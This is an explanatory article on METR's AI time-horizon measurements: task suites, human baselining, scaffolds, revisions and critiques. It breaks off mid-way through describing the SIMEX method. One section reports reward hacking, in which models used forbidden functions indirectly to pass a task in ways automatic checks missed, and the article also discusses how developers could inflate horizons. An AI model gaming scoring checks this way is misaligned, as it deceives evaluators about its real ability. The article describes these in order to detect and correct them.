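# METR's AI time-horizon measurements: how they are made, revised and criticised

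## What a time horizon is and what METR first reported

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, chiefly to learn whether they could become dangerous. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR aims to assess the near-term risk that people lose control of the most advanced AI, partly by finding out how test scores relate to real-world ability. In March 2025 it proposed a new unit for AI ability, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI system has an even chance of success. A system with a one-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR plotted the time horizons of successive AI models against their release dates and found exponential growth. The chart is now among the most cited evidence on how fast AI is improving.

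### Why METR wanted a new measure

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share a model gets right. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the time-horizon measure, described how benchmarks usually become saturated in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI risk. Models do badly on a new benchmark, then developers improve them until most scores are at 100%, or just below it because some questions contain errors. A saturated benchmark cannot separate a good model from a better one, so someone writes a harder benchmark and the process repeats.

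That makes it hard to compare models across years. A test easy enough for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is far too easy for o1, its 2024 reasoning model, so no single score puts both on one scale. In Rein's account, the field lacked a y-axis for plotting AI progress. People who wanted to know how far AI had come had to estimate for themselves how much harder the newer benchmarks were, and they disagreed.

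*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the measure, makes two further criticisms of benchmarks. Many consist of artificial tasks with little economic value, and some benchmark makers discard questions that current models can answer, which biases any comparison with people.

By 2025, AI models could answer doctoral-level science questions and solve mathematics olympiad problems, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR suspected that they mostly had the knowledge for each step but failed when they had to carry out many steps in a row. If so, testing models on longer tasks should reveal a weakness that harder exam questions don't.

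Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, worried that tasks count as equally hard if they take the same time, even when far fewer people can do one of them. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, but far fewer people have learned to solve the equation. Rein replied that this is more or less the intention. METR wants to factor out how rare the expertise is and get closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted that this idea is hard to pin down. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the kind of cleverness that exams test, which METR did not design it to measure.

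### Definitions and examples

METR uses "agent" to mean an AI model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Each attempt an agent makes at a task is a run, which ends in success or failure. A task's human time, which METR also calls task length, is how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR pays people to do most of the tasks while being timed, and estimates the human time for the rest. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes a shorter 80% horizon, but "time horizon" on its own means the 50% figure.

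The tasks in the 2025 paper give a feel for the scale:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples |
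| 8 hours | Write custom code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs about thirty times faster |

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest job that could stand alone as a paid project takes about an hour. Tasks that take less than a minute test a small piece of knowledge that a programmer would need and involve no planning.

The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish in an hour. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

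METR assembles tasks that range from seconds to many hours and finds how long each takes a human. It runs every agent on the tasks several times and records the successes and failures. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, which gives a high chance of success on short tasks and a low one on long tasks. The agent's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where each step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double.

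The horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so an agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. In the 2025 tests, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed some tasks that take people more than four hours, although the best horizon at the time was about one hour. An agent fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, so no one should rely on it for tasks of that length.

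### The March 2025 result

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 on 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software and AI research. The oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, could do some of the tasks that called for a few words of output and failed everything longer than a minute. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, from 2023 and 2024, had horizons somewhere between 5 and 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, reached about an hour. (The paper's abstract has "around 50 minutes" and its body 59.)

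The line through these points doubled every 212 days, or about every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth a year. The most recent models were above the line. Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had data on only a few models and found the difference hard to tell from noise.

METR used the result to explain why models could be brilliant but unreliable. In its announcement of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR reported that the models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks under four minutes but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks over about four hours. A model could therefore sometimes do work that would take an expert hours, but users could rely on it only for tasks of a few minutes.

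The extrapolation drew the most attention. If the trend held, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. METR argued that even a large measurement error would hardly matter to this forecast, because horizons measured as ten times too long would delay the date by only about two years. That is correct if the error is the same factor for every model, since a factor of ten is a bit more than three doublings and each doubling takes seven months. But if the tests overstate the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones, the slope of the trend is wrong too, which would distort a forecast made years ahead far more.

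### What METR has measured since

Growth since then has been faster than the 2025 trend. In January 2026 METR recalculated its estimates on a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, almost unchanged, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days, or grew roughly sevenfold each year, compared with threefold on the original trend.

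Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking that estimate literally, because the tasks included few very long ones and METR had often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it. Still, the horizon went from one hour to 12 in about a year, which would have taken about two years at the original pace. In January 2026 Cotra had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March the estimate was already half that, and she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

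By May 2026 METR's time-horizon measure, which it had devised in response to benchmark saturation, was also close to saturating. METR had warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need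 judgment than at coding.

### Three common misreadings

According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review said the original plot was often misinterpreted. The summary itself wrongly gives the plot's doubling time as four months instead of the seven reported in the 2025 paper. METR addresses the more serious misreadings on its results page.

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Many people misread them as the time an AI can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite, and partly because they have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. An agent that runs all night has not shown an eight-hour horizon,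 because a person might have done the same job in twenty minutes. METR does not publish the agents' own times, which vary a great deal with the company hosting the model and with the setup.

A two-hour horizon describes performance on the kinds of task METR uses, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and not on every two-hour task in every field. Rein said METR chose these fields because the dangers that most worry it depend on those skills, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the answers. He conceded that the choice may overstate what AI can do elsewhere, though he expected methods that work on software to carry over to other fields with some effort. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential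 trends at quite different levels. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of hours in programming could have one of minutes or seconds in something else.

Even within software, the 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third and failed on every run for another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. Trying again therefore helps with only some tasks, and a user can't tell which ones from the horizon alone.

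METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do anyone's day job, partly because its tasks cover a narrow range of fields and partly because of whom it times. These people are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without knowing its context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the code and the customers might need much less time for the same job, so eight hours on METR's scale can be much less than a day of that employee's work.

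The remaining difficulty is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their set than the tasks' length would predict. METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

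## The tasks in the suite and how AI agents are run on them

METR's tasks come from three sources: SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes all three. The original suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks, and the January 2026 revision, TH1.1, has 228.

| Source | Tasks in TH1.0 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time per task | Subject matter |
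|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single small steps in software work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research |

### The three sources

HCAST supplies most of the tasks. An HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. An agent can complete any of them by typing commands and editing text. METR wanted tasks that need economically useful skills and that someone with a few years' experience could do, so it didn't try to make them as hard as possible.

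Part of one task is to find the tallest building in the world in 1972 from a table of heights and completion dates. In one run, GPT-4o failed because it considered only buildings completed in 1972. The newer o1-preview correctly included all buildings completed by then. In two other tasks, the agent has to work out a hidden function when every test is costly. Both were among the hardest tasks for models relative to task length.

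METR groups similar tasks into families. In one family, the agent constructs crossword puzzles, some on a 3×3 grid and others on a 5×5 grid. An agent that can do one task in a family can usually do others, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. TH1.1 has 79 families, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians.

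RE-Bench tasks are open-ended research problems in which the agent tries to get the best score it can. One task starts with a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, are in the wrong order. The agent has to restore as much of the model's original performance as possible, and its score depends on how well the repaired model predicts ordinary web text. In another task, the agent must get GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to solve as many competition problems as possible in the programming language Rust. The score is the percentage of 175 problems, unseen by the agent, that GPT-3.5 solves.

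METR wrote the SWAA tasks because models from before 2023 fail nearly everything in HCAST and RE-Bench. Each task is a single step, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, deciding which team should investigate an alert, completing one word of code or doing simple arithmetic. METR wrote 71 tasks without running models on them, to avoid favouring any model. It then dropped five that more than one person had failed. Some tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Kwa and colleagues found that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

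### Turning scores into success or failure

A program scores every attempt. Many tasks have only a right and a wrong answer, but others are scored on a continuous scale. METR has to convert those scores into success or failure before it can calculate a time horizon, so it sets a threshold for each of these tasks at human performance.

METR paid people, called baseliners, to do the tasks while being timed. On HCAST tasks, an agent succeeds if it reaches the target score the baseliners were aiming for. On RE-Bench, the baseliners had eight hours to get the highest score they could, so an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised that average above what an expert could reach alone.

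The thresholds make a large difference for long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4% of its RE-Bench runs, and o3, an OpenAI model released two months later, succeeded in 40%. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly two hours, about twice the usual figure. They thought partial credit made better use of the eight-hour tasks but overstated the horizons of recent models, since it's easier to get an average score of 50% than to match a person half the time.

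Automatic scoring also limits the tasks METR can use. A program can only check answers in a predefined format, so fewer tasks can be open-ended or depend on judgment. This is one of several ways the tasks are less messy than real work.

### Running an evaluation

According to its results page, METR begins testing a new model by getting access to it and learning how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, METR has to set up access controls. If it is open-source, METR looks for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because most of the tasks are private.

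METR then chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of development tasks. These are separate from the test tasks, which makes METR less likely to tune the scaffold to the tasks on which the model is scored. METR also fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.

In 2025 METR ran most models in a simple scaffold called modular-public. The model issued one command at a time and saw its output before issuing the next, until it submitted an answer or reached a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, the model wrote a plan and proposed six possible commands, three that followed the plan and three that ignored it. It then rated each command twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average rating. By 2026 METR's choice of scaffolds also included Claude Code and Codex,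 the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models in the 2025 paper used the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat their results as a reasonable lower bound, and say that some models may be somewhat more capable than the tests showed.

The next step is to run the agent on the test set several times. Accounts of the number of runs differ:

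- Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task in 2025, with a few lost to technical faults. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, also gives about eight.
- In a note on its TH1.1 results from March 2026, METR still gave eight as typical, with some variation.
- The results page, which METR updated in May 2026, gives six.

METR may have switched from eight runs per task to six by February 2026, when it published its result for Claude Opus 4.6. That model's success rate on one task was 83%, which fits five successes in six runs but is impossible with eight runs.

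METR says a full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks would total 1,368, but six on each of the 162 tasks outside SWAA total 972, so METR's figure probably excludes SWAA, on which models since GPT-4 have almost never failed. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the software breaks or a task needs fixing, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

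Each run has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR checks afterwards that the model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out may fail a task it could have finished. Running out wasn't much of a problem in 2025. Most models' success rates levelled off far below the token limit, and more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would have been paid for the same task.

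Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs to see why they failed. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1 did this in only 2 of its 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

The software that runs the tests can affect the scores too. As part of the TH1.1 update, METR moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran five models on the original tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes under Vivaria and 6 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes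 under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks under both platforms and found very minor differences, such as horizons of 116 and 119 minutes for o3.

### Checking for reward hacking

An agent may get a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and counting such runs as successes would make the measured time horizon too long.

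METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious behaviour in the records of runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR calculates the time horizon only after this review, so the result depends partly on human judgment, even though a program does the initial scoring.

Some cheating is hard for a program to detect. In one of the original RE-Bench tasks, the agent must build a language model without certain standard functions, including division. Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used the forbidden functions indirectly, in ways that automatic checks missed, although this didn't meaningfully affect their results. When METR revised the suite for TH1.1, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to reward-hack, along with others that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

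### How the mix of tasks affects the result

METR's tasks are unevenly spread by how long they take humans. SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5 succeeded at 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its horizon lies somewhere between the two, where METR has very few tasks to help locate it.

The original suite also had few tasks between one and four hours long, the range the best models passed through in 2025. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 pointed out that there were only 14 and argued that this was far too few to support forecasts of advanced AI or comparisons between individual models.

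The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. METR still estimated its horizon at only 59 minutes, because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests in which the agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons. Whether or not that is true, a weakness in one subject can look like a weakness at a certain length if the tasks of that length are mostly about that subject.

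The example also shows how a company could raise its model's horizon. METR had published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a developer could train on similar problems. With so few tasks, one or two more successes would lengthen the horizon significantly, and success on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks might lengthen it even more. Shash42 didn't accuse any company of doing this deliberately. AI companies have commercial reasons to train models on programming and cybersecurity anyway, and Shash42 worried that METR measures these same skills.

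Critics are right that the sample is small, and METR's wide confidence intervals reflect this. On the original suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes (just under five hours), with a 95% confidence interval from less than two hours to about 21 hours. METR's chart therefore can't support ranking two models with similar horizons.

The general trend is harder to dismiss. One reader replied to shash42 that the evidence for exponential growth also includes six years of earlier models and similar trends on other sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend's slope more than any single horizon, because an easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon.

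The choice of tasks affects some models' horizons more than others. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks of a few hours, so an unusually easy batch of long tasks would raise GPT-5's horizon much more than GPT-4's. Something like this happened with TH1.1, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR concluded that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

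In a March 2026 note, METR names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. They also differ in topic and messiness, so the kind of task that happens to be common at a given length strongly affects the horizon. METR estimates that this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. By comparison, reasonable changes to the shape of the fitted curve shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

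More tasks would reduce the uncertainty, but METR would still have to decide which tasks belong in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon in terms of tasks drawn from some wider population. METR has described the kinds of task it wants but has no strict rule for selecting them. It acknowledged this when it released TH1.1, and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones. Strictly speaking, the two suites therefore measure slightly different things.

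The suite is now short of long tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the original suite, but none longer than 30 hours. According to Cotra, 19 of the software engineering tasks take people more than eight hours by METR's estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four reliably. A month after TH1.1's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* described it as nearly saturated. TH2, the suite in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, has longer tasks.

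### Public and private tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that AI developers don't train on them, deliberately or by accident. About 15% of TH1.1 is public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. The public versions come with a request not to train on them.

In its March 2026 note, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse on private tasks alone.

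To find the cause, METR looked at the public tasks on which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had not already succeeded every time:

| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve Rust problems | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
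| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Work out a hidden function | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| "Which does worse", a research task | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

METR attributed the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench. Its tasks are all eight hours long, so success on them counts as evidence of a long horizon, and the suite has few other tasks of that length to balance them.

One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised information about RE-Bench. The RE-Bench results fit the model's strong performance on other tasks where the aim is to improve a score. METR thought the scores looked legitimate and suspected that the gap only reflected how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

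That seems the most likely explanation, although the only public evidence against contamination is Anthropic's assurance and METR's brief checks. It also means that the estimate can be fragile even if nobody cheated. METR could reasonably have used only private tasks, and would then have reported a horizon of about seven hours instead of twelve.

Anthropic's statement doesn't settle shash42's concern about training on similar problems. Such training could make a model better at real research of the same kind, in which case the longer horizon would partly reflect a real improvement. But the horizon would still poorly predict how the model does on long tasks of other kinds.

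## How human completion times are measured

METR's scale is based on how long people take to do its tasks. If METR lists a two-hour task at eight hours, every agent that completes it gets credit for eight-hour work. METR calls timing people on its tasks "baselining".

### Who the baseliners are and how they work

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hires contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR reports that those who do software tasks have more experience than the others. METR tries to give people tasks in their own field, but Kwa and colleagues say the matching is unlikely to be perfect.

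The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It records their screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. An attempt doesn't count if the contractor used a forbidden AI tool.

*Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Nathan Witkin in Transformer, quotes the pay rates from METR's paper on HCAST. Contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners had spent on it. Whoever was fastest got a bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. On a task that averaged four hours, someone on $80 an hour would earn an extra $160 for succeeding and $320 for being fastest.

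This set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is far too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR therefore timed its own employees on the SWAA tasks with a custom web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. METR collected four timings for each multiple-choice task and three for each other task.

The eight-hour figure for RE-Bench tasks is the time limit METR set. METR never measured how long the tasks take to finish.

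For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Its employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, while contractors succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Even at $50 an hour, the 2,529 hours would cost about $126,000 before bonuses, which helps explain why most tasks have only a few timings. Nguyen and Fithian say a typical task in TH1.1 has about four attempts.

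### Averaging the successful attempts

METR combines the times of the successful attempts by taking their geometric mean. For three successful attempts, this is the cube root of the product of their times.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up. METR lists the task at two hours, the geometric mean of the three successful times (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. If the slowest successful person had taken eight hours instead of four, the ordinary average would have risen by 57% but the geometric mean by only 26%.

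Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task are roughly log-normal, so taking twice as long as usual is about as likely as taking half as long. They also found that the geometric mean predicted AI models' performance better than the ordinary average did.

In the example, the person who gave up has no effect on the result, whether they stopped after ten minutes or six hours. If they had finished in eight hours, the human time would have been the fourth root of 64, or about 2 hours 50 minutes. Leaving them out made the task look considerably shorter than it is for this group.

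Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. First, counting them properly would require fitting a curve for each task showing how people's chance of success rises with time, and METR would need far more attempts to do that. Second, many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise, while others gave up for no clear reason and may have been bored or interrupted. The pay scheme added to these failures, because a contractor stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving to another one.

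This method biases human times downwards, which makes models look less capable than they are. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest for long tasks, on which baseliners often failed more than half the time. If so, METR has understated the horizons of the newest models most and may be underestimating the pace of progress.

The failures also make it hard to say when AI will match people on these tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon in the same way as an AI model's and got about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight because METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to result from the incentives.

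The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* treats the human failures as a true measure of human reliability. It proposes an alternative horizon, the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend pointed to human-level performance in roughly 2026 or 2027. But the measure depends on where the S-shaped reliability curves for people and the model cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way. The 1.9-month figure therefore depends heavily on failures that METR thinks its own pay scheme helped to cause.

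### Tasks without a usable baseline

When nobody has attempted a task, or too few people have succeeded, a METR researcher estimates the human time, sometimes after consulting an expert. The researcher may use people's completion times on similar tasks, or the time taken by someone who was only testing that the task worked. METR had at least one person complete each task in the original suite to confirm that it was possible, but many of those people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so their times don't count as baselines.

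Kwa and colleagues used estimated human completion times for 21 HCAST tasks, about 12% of the original suite. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR uses expert estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, or about 66. METR timed people on all the SWAA tasks, so about 40% of the other tasks rely on estimates.

Estimated completion times are more common among the longest tasks, as Cotra pointed out, so the horizons of the newest models depend on estimates much more than GPT-4's does. If researchers tend to overestimate how long these tasks take, recent progress looks faster than it was, and if they tend to underestimate, it looks slower. The problem grows as tasks get longer. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in a separate appendix to their update on TH2.

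### What baseliners don't know

Baseliners, like new hires, start each task without its context, by which Kwa and colleagues mean what an experienced employee knows that is neither in the instructions nor familiar to most outside experts. For example, someone who maintains a piece of software may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs and know where to look in the code. They also know whether their employer would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

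To see how much context matters, METR compared the staff who maintain one of its code repositories with outside contractors on several real issues from that repository. The maintainers also graded the contractors' solutions. A score of 1 meant the solution was acceptable as it was, 0.75 meant it had small flaws but was still acceptable, and 0.25 meant it needed changes before it could be accepted.

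| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an analysis step that stops with a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights the runs | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| One half of a two-part issue (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
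| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's solution still needed work.

Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. None of them wrote the comments correctly in about 30 runs, although the job took a maintainer less than five minutes. At the time o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so it should rarely fail a five-minute task but often fail a 93-minute one.

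That supports METR's choice to compare models with people who lack context, though so few issues can show only rough agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a horizon of 29 minutes, got full marks on all five attempts at the issue that took a contractor 69 minutes. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

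METR designed its tasks to need little context, so these ratios don't apply directly to its suite, but some of the gap remains. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

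The baseliners' skill has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the listed times shorter than the average engineer would need. On balance, METR expects the listed times to be longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job.

Whether missing context lengthens all tasks by the same factor matters for the trend. It doesn't seem to on the four issues, where contractors took between 69 and 113 minutes whether the maintainer had needed five minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project than a multiplier.

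A small check on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software issues, gave a similar result. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues that the annotators expected to take under 15 minutes. They took two to three hours on two issues estimated at one to four hours, roughly as expected.

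If the same is true of METR's suite, missing context exaggerates the length of short tasks most. This would have inflated the horizons of models like GPT-4 by a larger factor than those of newer models, making METR's trend slightly too shallow. But this evidence comes from only ten tasks, and METR's contractors had less to learn on the tasks in its suite.

### Noise and the longest horizons

Even people with similar backgrounds take very different amounts of time on the same task. In its March 2026 note on uncertainty, METR estimated this spread from tasks with several successful attempts. It treated each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used the geometric mean as its best guess at that length. About 80% of single attempts took between about a third of the true length and three times the true length.

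Averaging reduces this noise. Under METR's model, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time.

Researchers' estimates are less accurate. METR checked them on tasks whose length a researcher had estimated before anyone was timed completing them. About 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the other tasks could be worse, since METR can check only those for tasks that a baseliner has completed.

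Such errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest listed times are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Suppose a suite has many tasks that really take about eight hours and hardly any that take 24. Most of the tasks listed at 24 hours will then be eight-hour tasks with overestimated times. An agent that can do eight-hour work will complete many of them, and METR will credit it with 24-hour work. This matters most for the strongest models, because weaker ones fail the longest tasks whatever their listed length.

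METR estimated the effect in two ways. The simpler one was to cap the human times, counting any task listed at more than eight hours as exactly eight. This affects at most 26 tasks in TH1.1, because five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more are RE-Bench tasks already listed at eight. The cap reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15% and changed those of older models less.

Some horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap, which suggests that a few wildly overestimated tasks don't explain their length. But a cap can't correct the estimate for a task that METR lists at six hours but that takes two.

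The other method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but it's easy to add more and see what happens:

1. METR multiplied the listed human times by further random factors, which were larger for estimates than for timed tasks and smaller for tasks with many timings. It left the SWAA times alone.
2. It made 200 noisy copies of the data at each level of added noise and recalculated the horizons on every copy.
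3. It fitted a curve showing how the horizon grew with the added noise.
4. It followed the curve backwards, past the real data, to the point where there would be no noise at all.

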